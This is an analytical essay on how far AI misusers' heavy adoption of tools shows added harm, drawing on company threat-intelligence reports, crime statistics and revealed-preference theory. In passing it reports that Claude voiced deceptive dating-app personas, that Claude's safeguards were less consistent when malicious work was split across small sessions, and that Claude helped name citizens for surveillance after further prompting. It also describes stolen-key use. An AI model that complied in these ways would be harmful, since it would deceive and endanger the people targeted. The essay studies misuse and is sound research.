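# Inferring harm from how heavily misusers adopt AI tools

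## What is being inferred, and from what?

Scammers, propagandists and hackers use commercial AI systems in their work, and the companies that sell those systems publish accounts of the cases they catch. In April 2026, for example, a China-based app studio ran a network of more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 invented characters, voiced by the AI model Claude, chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human and sold users more messages when their allowance ran out. It isn't obvious what this case proves, though readers naturally take such accounts as evidence that AI makes these people more harmful.

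Heavy use of AI certainly proves reliance on it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It counted about 2.36 million messages from the AI characters over a fortnight, and roughly three AI characters in the apps for every real person, but published no figure for what the users spent. Even with that figure, we would still need to know what they would have spent if the apps had been staffed some other way.

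A misuser is a person or group that uses AI to defraud people, deceive the public covertly or break into computer systems. Adoption means that a misuser has taken up an AI tool, and it is heavy when the misuser uses the tool often or for many different tasks. Uplift is how much more harm a misuser does with AI than in the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the tool. An AI company can see adoption in its own records but not uplift, because the counterfactual never happened.

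How much harm AI added depends on what the dating-app studio would have done without it. The studio already paid gig workers to make video calls and answer some of the messages. If a hired typist could send 1,000 messages a day (an invented figure), replacing Claude would have taken about 170 typists. If the studio would have hired them, AI saved it their wages, and users lost roughly what they would have lost anyway. If it would have found the wages too high and run only a tenth of the conversations, most of the harm, whatever its size, is uplift. The 2.36 million messages are equally consistent with both possibilities.

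Uplift also depends on whether one imagines taking away a single product or all AI tools. The studio used other companies' models too, one to suggest replies to the gig workers and another to make profile pictures, so it might have switched if it had lost access to Claude. The uplift from a single product can be close to zero even when the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

Anthropic's definition of uplift is close to the one above. The company describes it as a boost in capability, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and its investigators look for it along three dimensions: speed, scale and depth. Capability and harm are different quantities. A hacker who now needs three hours for a break-in that used to take three days has gained capability, but the victim's loss may be no larger. Speed, scale and depth describe the misuser's operation, and an investigator can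 often judge them without learning what anybody lost. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) covers only capability, defining harmful capability uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over public documents, search engines and ordinary software.

### From use to harm in five steps

Spelled out, the argument from adoption to harm runs like this:

1. Misusers use AI heavily.
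2. Misusers want results: money, influence or access to other people's systems.
3. So they expect AI to help them get those results.
4. So AI does help them.
5. So harm rises.

Each step can fail separately. The misusers a company catches may be heavy users even if the rest are not; Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and warned that they were not typical. The person using the AI may also not be the one who wants results. A contractor who writes propaganda for a client may want to work short days and bill for many articles, and AI can make both possible whether or not anyone reads the articles.

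Inferring that misusers expect AI to help them, because they want results and choose to use it, relies on what economists call revealed preference, the inference from what people choose to what they value or expect to benefit from. But people also take up tools because they are cheap or new, or because everyone else has them. Even a sincere expectation may be wrong. Advertisers also spend money on influencing people, and they often misjudge what it achieves. And AI may help misusers without increasing their victims' losses. This last possibility is the easiest to overlook, because "AI helps scammers" sounds so much like "AI helps scammers take more money".

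Modest doubts about each step compound. If each of the five claims has a probability of 0.8, given that the ones above it hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. This differs from the probability that AI increases harm, because AI could also do so in ways outside the argument, for instance by drawing in beginners who had never tried fraud and who use the tool only lightly.

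The argument also doesn't show how much harm rises, even if every step holds. The increase could be one per cent or tenfold, and anyone deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know which.

### What harm is made of

To see where AI could make a difference, it helps to break harm into three factors:

harm = number of attempts × success rate × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed versions of this model for nine kinds of cyberattack. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, and estimates every factor twice, once with little or no AI as a baseline and once with attackers using AI. Because the factors multiply, changes in them multiply too. For example, if AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate by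 half, harm triples.

A hypothetical scammer approaches 1,000 people a month. One in a hundred pays, losing $500. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What AI changes | Attempts | Success rate | Damage per success | Harm to victims | Scammer's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 1,000 | 1% | $500 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| More people approached | 3,000 | 1% | $500 | $15,000 | $2,000 |
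| More convincing messages | 1,000 | 2% | $500 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Richer victims | 1,000 | 1% | $800 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Less paid labour | 1,000 | 1% | $500 | $5,000 | $500 |

The scammer who only saves on labour keeps $4,500 a month instead of $3,000, a 50% gain that is a strong reason to use AI every day. The victims lose the same $5,000 as before. It is therefore correct to infer from this scammer's heavy use that AI helps, but wrong to infer that harm rises. A company looking at its records might have trouble telling this customer from the one who tripled the number of people approached, since both would use AI steadily and want to continue.

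Cheaper fraud can still increase harm, however. Anthropic argued in September that AI lowers the skill and labour that each hacking campaign takes while leaving the potential payoffs "largely unchanged", so more targets become worth attacking. Suppose the same invented scammer, whose cost per approach has fallen from $2 to 50 cents, has a second list of 1,000 warier people, of whom only 0.2% would pay $500. Each approach to someone on that list brings in $1 on average, which would have lost money at the old cost but makes a profit at the new one. If the scammer works through the second list as well, harm rises from $5,000 to $6,000. The 75% cut in costs led to this 20% rise in harm only because there were more people to approach and the scammer approached them, neither of which follows from the use of AI.

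The factors can also move in opposite directions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that, for the most demanding kinds of intrusion, AI draws in less skilled attackers, most of whom fail. If skilled hackers make 100 attempts and succeed in 20, and AI then brings in newcomers who make 400 attempts and also succeed in 20, the overall success rate drops from 20% to 8% but the number of successful attacks doubles. An observer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI was making hackers worse. By the definition of uplift, all of the newcomers' successes count, because without AI they would have had none. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and look only at the number of attempts. If scam messages triple while the share of people who fall for them drops by two thirds, losses stay the same.

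In Murray and colleagues' models, the AI systems of the time raised expected damage for seven of the nine kinds of attack. No single factor accounted for most of the rise. AI increased both the quantity and the quality of attacks, in proportions that varied by kind of attack. This is a reason to examine each factor separately rather than assume that AI mainly increases the number of attacks.

### Why reason from use at all?

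Inferring harm from adoption can go wrong in many ways, but the two obvious sources for measuring uplift directly, laboratory tests and crime statistics, each leave out something essential.

A laboratory test measures what a model can do. For example, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested 14 language models on long, multi-step tasks in romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It ran more than 20,000 evaluations and scored the replies against criteria developed with law-enforcement experts. Of the replies, 88.5% scored low on whether a fraudster could use them directly, and 67.5% scored low on whether they gave more than a basic web search would. The 5 to 7% that looked ready to use, or showed specialised insight, came almost entirely from freely downloadable models with weakened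 or missing safeguards.

AISI concluded that the text models it tested gave limited practical help with fraud. In the dating apps, however, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, no single conversation revealed the deception, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Scoring a model on ready-made fraud material is a poor way to judge how much it helps a scheme that relies on small talk. AISI itself noted that real-world usefulness is hard to measure, because fraudsters conceal what they do and reports of fraud do not always identify the model.

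Murray and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy for risk, and they built risk models to try to link the two. The risk models rely on the judgement of cybersecurity experts, and of language models simulating experts, about how a given benchmark score would change each factor. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

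Crime statistics have the opposite weakness because they record losses but little about AI's part in them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that victims of online crime made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, the FBI tagged 22,364 (about 2.2%) as related to AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses, or 4.3%. The tag means only that the complaint mentions AI, and the FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

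The FBI suspects that the tag misses many cases. Investment scams with a reported link to AI cost victims $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI took the difference to show that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, since a good fake is hard to spot, but the same difference would appear if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing how many scammers use AI, so the inference again depends on a premise about adoption. Even a perfect tag would include some harm that would have happened without AI. The $893 million is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on uplift.

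Databases that collect AI incidents from news stories have a related problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the count doubles even though AI is no more dangerous per use.

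The remaining source is the AI companies' own records, which reach the public mostly through threat-intelligence disclosures. In these reports, a company describes misusers it has found and how they worked. The reports concern real misusers carrying out actual operations, and for many kinds of misuse they are the only field evidence. But they cover only part of an operation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that misusers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

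Companies do infer danger from such records. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity by a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. It concluded that the riskiest attackers differed from the rest in letting AI run the stages of an attack without human intervention, which the catalogue had no entries for. But in its September report, Anthropic cautioned that autonomy and harm are separate matters. In several of the most serious break-ins it described, a human had directed every step.

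## What do AI companies report, and what do their reports miss?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft regularly publish threat-intelligence reports. An operation has to pass through several stages before it appears in one, and some kinds are much more likely to get through than others.

### From a suspicious account to a published case

Companies often discover misuse through automated monitoring. They run classifiers, programs that scan conversations for signs of prohibited use, and watch for odd account behaviour, such as traffic from known resellers. Other cases begin with a tip. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, which are organised attempts to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic found seven through its own detection and investigations. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner told it about one in the Central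 African Republic, and OpenAI, which had seen repeat offenders on its own platform, told it about one in Kenya.

Investigators then try to find out who is behind an account and what else they run by comparing its conversations with websites, social media posts and public reporting. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed that a set of supposedly independent news sites had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The sites shared hosting, which let investigators tie about 70 of them to one Claude account and trace the operation to a French advertising agency. They could not confirm which clients had commissioned the articles.

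The company bans the accounts, adjusts its detection systems to catch similar activity, and often passes identifying details to other companies and the authorities. A ban doesn't always end the activity. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that was supplying Claude to researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator regained access within days.

Last, the company chooses which cases to publish and how much to reveal. Anthropic's report covers seven areas, from hacking to weapons development, and includes only one case study of scams and fraud, the dating apps. The company was looking for notable and novel cases, so the number of case studies doesn't measure how common fraud is among its users. It also withheld the names of institutions and countries in five cases about biological research, to protect scientists who may have meant no harm, so outsiders can't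 check the details.

### What the companies have found

OpenAI began its series of misuse reports in February 2024 with one on hackers linked to governments, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, was at least the tenth. By October 2025 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks, or about two a month, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI October 2025 Threat Intelligence Report Disrupts 40+ Malicious AI Networks* (2025). OpenAI concluded at that point that misusers were fitting AI into methods they already had, and it saw no new tactics or offensive capability. For instance, it described a crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, that was trying to make its scam routines more efficient and less prone to error.

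OpenAI also rates how far each influence operation spread, using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. In May 2024 it exposed five operations and rated none above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put two campaigns of Chinese origin in Category One. Then, in October 2026, OpenAI put a Russian operation in Category Five and an Iranian one in Category Four. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these were OpenAI's first high-impact ratings.

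The scale rates a whole operation, whatever part AI played in it, so the jump from Two to Five doesn't by itself show that AI had become better at propaganda. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Across the 30 influence operations OpenAI had exposed by then, those that got stories into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) had already noted in February that all the scams and influence operations it covered used AI-generated content but achieved very different results. Since they all used AI, its use alone can't explain why some did better than others.

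Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The September 2026 report describes its cases in detail but doesn't give the total number of operations Anthropic disrupted, so there is no figure to compare with OpenAI's 40. Anthropic rated eight of the report's nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, placing one in Category One, three in Two, three in Three and one in Four. Most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement.

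Google and Microsoft see more than AI conversations. Google's threat reports cover the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as its own Gemini, and Google also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. According to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals and state-backed hackers who increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. Google subtitled the November edition "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", where "agentic" means that the AI carries out many steps by itself. Markovic (2026) reported in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that one system in that edition exploited software flaws that already had fixes, without any human input.

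Microsoft (2026) concluded in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, that AI was speeding up both attack and defence. In *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, Geller (2026) noted that the attacks AI now automates include ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. If hackers and defenders both get faster, hackers may gain real uplift from AI while total damage stays flat.

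These companies' counts can't simply be added together, because networks, accounts and people are different units. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while a single reseller's connection served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Two companies may also count the same operation, as could easily happen with the one in Kenya.

### Old techniques, lower costs

Anthropic's September 2026 conclusions about hacking sound much more alarming than OpenAI's from October 2025. Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It reported that a lone activist, profit-seeking criminals and a state spy operation had each sustained campaigns against many victims, and that such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier.

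The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic also found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, as earlier hackers did. The change, in Anthropic's view, was that attacks cost less. OpenAI's statement was about novelty, but an old technique can do far more damage if a misuser applies it to more targets.

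Still, hacking probably did change between the two reports. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI ran attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026 it had found this method in every class of hacker it investigated, and anyone could download free software, such as the PentAGI framework, that reproduced much of the setup. Google's reports that autumn also suggest a change, and they are partly independent evidence because Google also looks at tools that other companies make.

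Propaganda shows much less sign of a shift. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to OpenAI, even the two high-impact operations of October 2026 closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the workflows made easier. So the alarming report and the modest one differ partly because they cover different subjects. A reader who compares Anthropic on hacking with OpenAI on propaganda will see a bigger change over time than one who follows either subject alone.

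Neither company measured the change against a comparison group. When Anthropic's investigators judged that a campaign would once have needed a team, they were estimating from experience the labour it would have taken, not the losses it caused. The comparisons over time also rest on very few cases. Anthropic noted that the dating apps operated on a much larger scale than a Telegram bot it had found in 2025, which wrote dating-app messages for scammers. That is true of those two schemes, but Anthropic picked them for being notable, so they can't establish a trend.

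### Who gets caught

Most basically, the reports leave out the total number of misusers. The 40 networks in OpenAI's reports could be most of the networks misusing its products or one in a thousand, and the reports would look the same. Without the total, nobody can say what share of misusers use AI heavily, or whether that share is growing.

Anthropic once published something closer to a systematic count. Alongside its five biological case studies, it reviewed 30 days of Claude use by state institutions that it called adversarial. It counted about 35 separate research projects, and most of these were routine scientific work with civilian aims. The five case studies alone would have given readers a very different picture of what those institutions use Claude for. The review still covered only activity that Anthropic could link to the institutions.

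A company is also more likely to catch heavy misusers than light ones, even if their individual conversations are no more suspicious. Suppose that each session with an AI model has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm. A misuser with *n* sessions then has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of raising at least one, which is about 5% for 5 sessions and about 60% for 90.

If 100 of 1,000 operations were heavy users and 900 were light users, the company would catch 60 heavy users and 45 light ones at those rates. It might then publish the cases it finds most striking, say ten of the heavy users and one of the light. All these numbers are invented.

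| Stage | Heavy users | Light users | Heavy users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Caught | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Published | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Heavy users make up a tenth of all misusers, more than half of those caught, and nearly all of those the public reads about. Even if every published case were accurate, readers would therefore get the wrong impression of how heavily misusers typically use AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the cases observed differ from those not observed.

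The odds of heavy use among misusers who are caught equal the true odds multiplied by the detection rate for heavy users divided by the rate for light users. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of detection rates is 60/5, or 12, so the odds among those caught are 12 to 9, or about 57% heavy users. Anyone who knew the ratio could divide by it to get the true odds, but the companies don't publish detection rates and can't easily know them, since their files don't include the misusers they miss. If the company caught heavy and light users at the same rate, the 57% figure would be correct.

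Better detection can also look like a change in behaviour. If the company had caught only 30% of heavy users the year before, it would have found 30 of them and 45 light users, so heavy users would have made up 40% of its cases. The rise to 57% would come entirely from better detection. Companies do keep changing their methods. Anthropic, for example, feeds the findings of each investigation back into its detection systems. So when a company reports more intensive use than in the previous year, some of the increase may come from changes in how it detects misuse.

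Carelessness matters as well as volume. Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles to Claude. The Bangladeshi propagandist ran a program called "fake_news_3.py". More careful misusers break their work into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the same user spread the work over small, separate sessions. Writing about biological research, Anthropic remarked that overt malicious intent often suggests that someone is not very sophisticated.

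The published cases may therefore exaggerate how heavily misusers rely on AI and understate how skilled the best of them are. These errors do not predictably cancel out, because how much misusers use AI is different from what they can do with it.

The two can also combine to make heavy use and skill look linked when they aren't. Suppose half of the heavy users and half of the light users are careful. The company catches 90% of careless heavy users and 30% of careful ones, since even careful people slip up over 90 sessions. Among light users, it catches 9% of the careless and 1% of the careful. Overall, it still catches 60% of heavy users and 5% of light users. But 25% of the heavy users it catches are careful, compared with 10% of the light users it catches. An analyst who studied every case in the company's files might conclude that heavy users are more careful and credit AI for it, although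 the two groups are equally careful in the whole population.

The reports can still show that a kind of misuse is possible. One well-documented break-in in which AI did most of the work proves that such break-ins happen, however the company found it. But readers go wrong when they treat the published cases as a representative sample of misuse.

### What happens out of sight

A company sees only what misusers do with its own products. Open-weight models, whose developers release the trained files for anyone to run, can operate on a misuser's own computer and leave no record with any company. In February 2026, OpenAI described a strategy for covert online operations that relied on running Chinese open-weight models locally. OpenAI would not see operators who followed that strategy. The Chinese campaigns of June 2026 instead used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy, and OpenAI could not say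 why their operators chose it.

Misusers also divide work between models, as OpenAI observed in February 2026, so someone who looks like a light user in one company's records may be a heavy user of AI overall. The platform that Anthropic banned in May used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A single company's figures can therefore be far too low as a measure of how much misusers rely on AI in general, though this is a smaller problem for a company measuring misuse of its own product.

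Conversely, non-AI work can dominate an operation that a company knows only through its AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts promoting a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's models had not generated the articles on the institute's website. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI described AI as a supporting tool in the operation, a conclusion it could reach only because its investigators looked well beyond the company's own records.

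Companies see even less of what happens after the misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that it can't see influence operations once they go live, and that it then depends on public reporting and other companies' data. Often the only evidence of an effect is what the misusers themselves report. A platform built to manipulate Malaysian elections had a dashboard showing millions of likes and views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those numbers. The Russian operators whom OpenAI placed in Category Five took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

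With hacking, a company may see more of what happens, because its model sometimes runs commands inside the victim's network. But the losses usually come later, when criminals sell the data or collect a ransom. Anthropic reported that one group had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim, but not how much the group received.

Early bans make the outcomes even harder to interpret. Anthropic stopped the French agency's network before it could build an audience and rated it Category Two. If an operation reached 1,000 people in its first month and its audience doubled every month, it would reach 32,000 in its sixth month, but a ban after two months would stop it at 2,000. A low rating may mean that AI was no help or that the company intervened in time, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

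Follow-up can also lower an estimate of harm. In October 2024 OpenAI placed one operation in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) looked again, the main X account of the operation's African news brand had 172 followers. The brand's YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media. Most published cases never get this kind of follow-up.

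The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found ample documentation that criminals use AI-generated content, but limited systematic data on how common and how severe these crimes are. Company disclosures document such crimes well. Publishing more case studies would not fill either gap, however, because measuring prevalence would require a known population and known detection rates, and measuring severity would require following victims after the misuser has left the platform.

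### What the publishers have at stake

The companies that publish these reports have a stake in what they find. Google and Microsoft both sell security products, and a frightening account of AI-driven attacks is good for that business whether or not it is accurate. Google released its November findings with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post in which it promises to explain both how attackers are turning to autonomous attacks and how a Google security product defends against them.

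OpenAI was both an investigator and a target in June 2026. One of the Chinese campaigns opposed the building of data centres, which OpenAI needs, and accounts connected to the other spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found that almost nobody had engaged with the posts, but it called the operation significant because of what it revealed about the operators' intentions. Anthropic used its September report to accuse rival AI developers of copying its models. It also noted that, apart from one case of such copying, none of the misuse involved its most advanced models, which have stronger safeguards.

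AI companies also have reasons to play the danger down. A company that admits its product made criminals more destructive risks lawsuits, regulation and nervous customers. It suits the company to find that criminals only used the tool to do old things faster. A finding of low reach suits it too, because it can credit its own safeguards. Since a company may have reasons both to exaggerate and to minimise, knowing that it has an interest doesn't tell a reader which way to correct its conclusions.

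Readers can better judge a particular statement by asking whether it serves the interests of the company making it. Anthropic admitted that Claude refused to produce a surveillance report for Chinese security officials and then, after further prompting, helped name ten private citizens for "control". It also admitted that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic had little to gain from these admissions, so they deserve more trust than its praise for its newest safeguards.

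Outsiders can also check some of the facts, because Anthropic published web addresses and account names from many of its cases. In July 2026, Microsoft independently described the method that Russian spies in Anthropic's report used to attack hotel guests through the hotel's Wi-Fi. Such checks can confirm that an operation existed and how it worked, but not how many other operations the company saw and left out of its reports.

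## When does choosing a tool show that it works?

AI companies rarely learn what victims lose, so anyone who infers harm from adoption relies on the misusers' own judgement of whether the tools work. People who keep using AI to get money or influence presumably know whether it helps. Economists have argued over this kind of inference since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on people's choices alone.

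Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction people get from goods, but nobody knew how to measure it. Samuelson wanted to "start anew" without it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she reveals that she prefers apples. If she takes the pears the next day at the same prices, her choices are inconsistent. Hendrik Houthakker completed the project in 1950, according to the philosopher Lukas Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024). People whose choices pass a strict enough test of consistency buy as if they were maximising utility, so an economist can use their past purchases to predict new ones without claiming to know what goes on in their heads.

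A consistent choice can still be a bad one, such as buying the same lottery ticket every week. People who model consumer choice usually set this problem aside, Beck notes, by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information and only true beliefs about the goods. That assumption does little harm when the goods are apples, but with AI tools we are trying to find out whether the buyers' beliefs are true.

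### Wants, beliefs and motives

Beck illustrates the difficulty with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would be bad at predicting what she eats next. Choices depend both on what people want and on what they think their options are, so a choice alone reveals neither. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called the notion of revealed preference unclear in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) and urged economists to abandon it. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that economists themselves treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs, even if some of them describe their method differently.

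Beck was replying to several philosophers who have recently defended the view that a preference, in economics, is just a pattern of choice. Even if they are right, their definition can't support the argument from adoption to harm. If preferring a tool just means choosing it, "misusers prefer to work with AI" only repeats that they use it. To infer from misusers' use of AI that it helps them, we need the everyday notion of preference and some reason to think that their beliefs are accurate.

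Some buyers of AI have been in Sam's position. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. The customers paid because they believed Claude was worth the money. We can't infer from their payments whether it was, since they were using a different model.

An observer can sometimes prove that a choice rests on a mistake. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine someone betting on a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55. Anyone who wants the money and bets on tails must believe that the probability of tails, *p*, is above 55%, because only then is 0.45*p* larger than 0.55(1 − *p*). If this person has just watched six heads in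 a row, the natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due", rather than a strange preference for losing money on tails.

A scammer who pays for AI is also placing a bet. Köszegi and Rabin can call the coin bettor mistaken because they know the true odds, but nobody outside the scam knows the scammer's odds. The purchase shows that the scammer expects AI to be worth the price, but we need separate evidence about results to tell whether that expectation is correct.

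A person's choice also doesn't show their motive. The economist Amartya Sen was an early critic of defining preference by behaviour, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes his example of the last apple in a bowl, which someone may want very much but be too polite to take. A propagandist who writes with AI may likewise be trying to impress a manager who is fond of new technology. Impressing the manager would benefit the propagandist even if the AI attracted no extra readers.

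### A rule for adoption

Let us grant that misusers know what they want and weigh it sensibly. Then a misuser adopts an AI tool when

expected private gain > price + effort + expected cost of exposure

Private gain is how much more the misuser gets from the tool than from the best alternative, in extra takings, saved wages or shorter hours. Effort is the time spent setting the tool up and correcting its mistakes. The expected loss from exposure is the probability that using the tool gets the misuser banned or caught, multiplied by the resulting loss.

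When someone adopts a tool, we can infer that they expect to gain more from it than it costs. This gives a lower bound on the expected gain but no upper bound. A misuser who expects to gain $40 from a tool that costs $35 makes the same choice as one who expects to gain $40,000.

The hypothetical scammer from earlier takes $500 from each of ten victims a month and spends $2,000 on costs. This scammer could buy a $20 monthly subscription to a chatbot or pay two programmers $3,000 a month each for four months to build a custom system that runs for a year. All the numbers are invented.

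| Cost per month of use | Subscription | Custom system |
|---|---|---|
| Price (fees and servers) | $20 | $1,000 |
| Effort | $10 (one hour) | $2,000 ($24,000 of work over 12 months) |
| Expected cost of exposure | $5 (1% chance of losing $500) | $200 (10% chance in the year of losing the $24,000 system) |
| Lowest expected gain that justifies adoption | $35 | $3,200 |

The scammer could cover the cost of the subscription with one extra victim every 14 months, or with no extra victims by saving four hours of typing a month, valued at $10 an hour. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the subscription about how much the scammer gains, and nothing about whether the gain comes at the victims' expense.

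The custom system is different because savings alone can't justify its price. It costs $3,200 a month, while the scammer's existing costs are only $2,000, so even if the AI eliminated all of them, the scammer would need another $1,200 a month to break even. If that money comes from victims, the scammer must expect to take at least 24% more from them. It might instead come from other scammers, since some people build criminal tools to sell or rent, as with the Telegram bot from 2025 that wrote dating-app messages. Their investment shows that they expect customers, but those customers may be wrong about what the tool does for them.

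However, the scammer decides to spend the $24,000 before the system exists. Building it is therefore strong evidence that the scammer expected it to work, but that expectation was untested. By the time results come in, the money is gone, and it makes sense to keep the system running as long as it brings in slightly more than enough to cover its monthly fees and the risk of exposure. Continuing is therefore only weak evidence that the system works, even though the scammer has seen results. Rebuilding a system after losing it is the most informative choice, because the scammer spends the large sum again, this time knowing how the system performed.

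An elaborate system is also weaker evidence of hard work than it used to be. The dating-app studio used Claude both to build its apps and to voice their characters. A lone activist built a search engine for leaked personal data, along with its ranking system and tests, with Claude's help. If AI cuts four months of programming to one week, the effort in the table falls to about $125 a month, and we can infer correspondingly less from the system's existence about what its builder expected.

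### What misusers pay and risk for access

Many misusers don't pay the advertised price. The dating-app studio got its access to Claude through resellers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer the service. Anthropic published no resale prices, so we don't know what price to use in the rule. Resellers often advertise discounts, which they can afford if the access they sell is stolen. Criminals collect API keys, strings of characters that let a program use a customer's account at that customer's expense. Reseller networks use up one stolen key and move on to the next.

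Other misusers steal keys for their own use. In spring 2026 the activist with the search engine, a French speaker, used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and news media. The activist had written a scanner to find keys that people had accidentally left in public software packages, and rotated between the keys it found. Anthropic also investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. When the suspected affiliates found AI keys in a victim's systems, they moved their own work onto those keys, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

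A large AI bill is much weaker evidence that the tool is valuable if the user stole access to it. A misuser who spends $5,000 of their own money on AI in a month must expect at least $5,000 of benefit. A thief who runs up the same bill on someone else's account need only expect enough benefit to justify the effort of finding the key, and can therefore keep using AI on hopeless targets.

Stolen access isn't quite free, though. A thief who uses up a key loses the money they could have made by selling it, although we can't say how much without resale prices. Stolen keys also help hide the thief's identity, because the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name. Some misusers might steal access for this reason even though they would have paid for it, so we can't infer how much they value AI from the fact that they paid nothing.

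Persistence is better evidence, because misusers have to make the effort themselves. Those who return after a ban have already seen what the tool does for them. The Bangladeshi propagandist who used 29 accounts evidently thought Claude was worth some inconvenience. The developer of the platform that supplied Claude to biologists was not involved in fraud, propaganda or hacking, and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks of the ban.

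A misuser's return after a ban is stronger evidence that the tool works if returning is hard. If opening an account takes ten minutes, opening 29 takes less than five hours. The market in resold accounts makes returning even easier, so a long list of banned accounts can make a misuser seem more determined than they are.

People may go to great lengths to get a tool because they hope it will work, even if they have never used it. A group of Russian-speaking criminals attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Their stated goal was to get into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and they tried more than a dozen routes without success. Since they had never used the model, their effort shows only what they expected of it. They also had reason to attack AI companies for the valuable keys they hold.

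### Private gain and total harm

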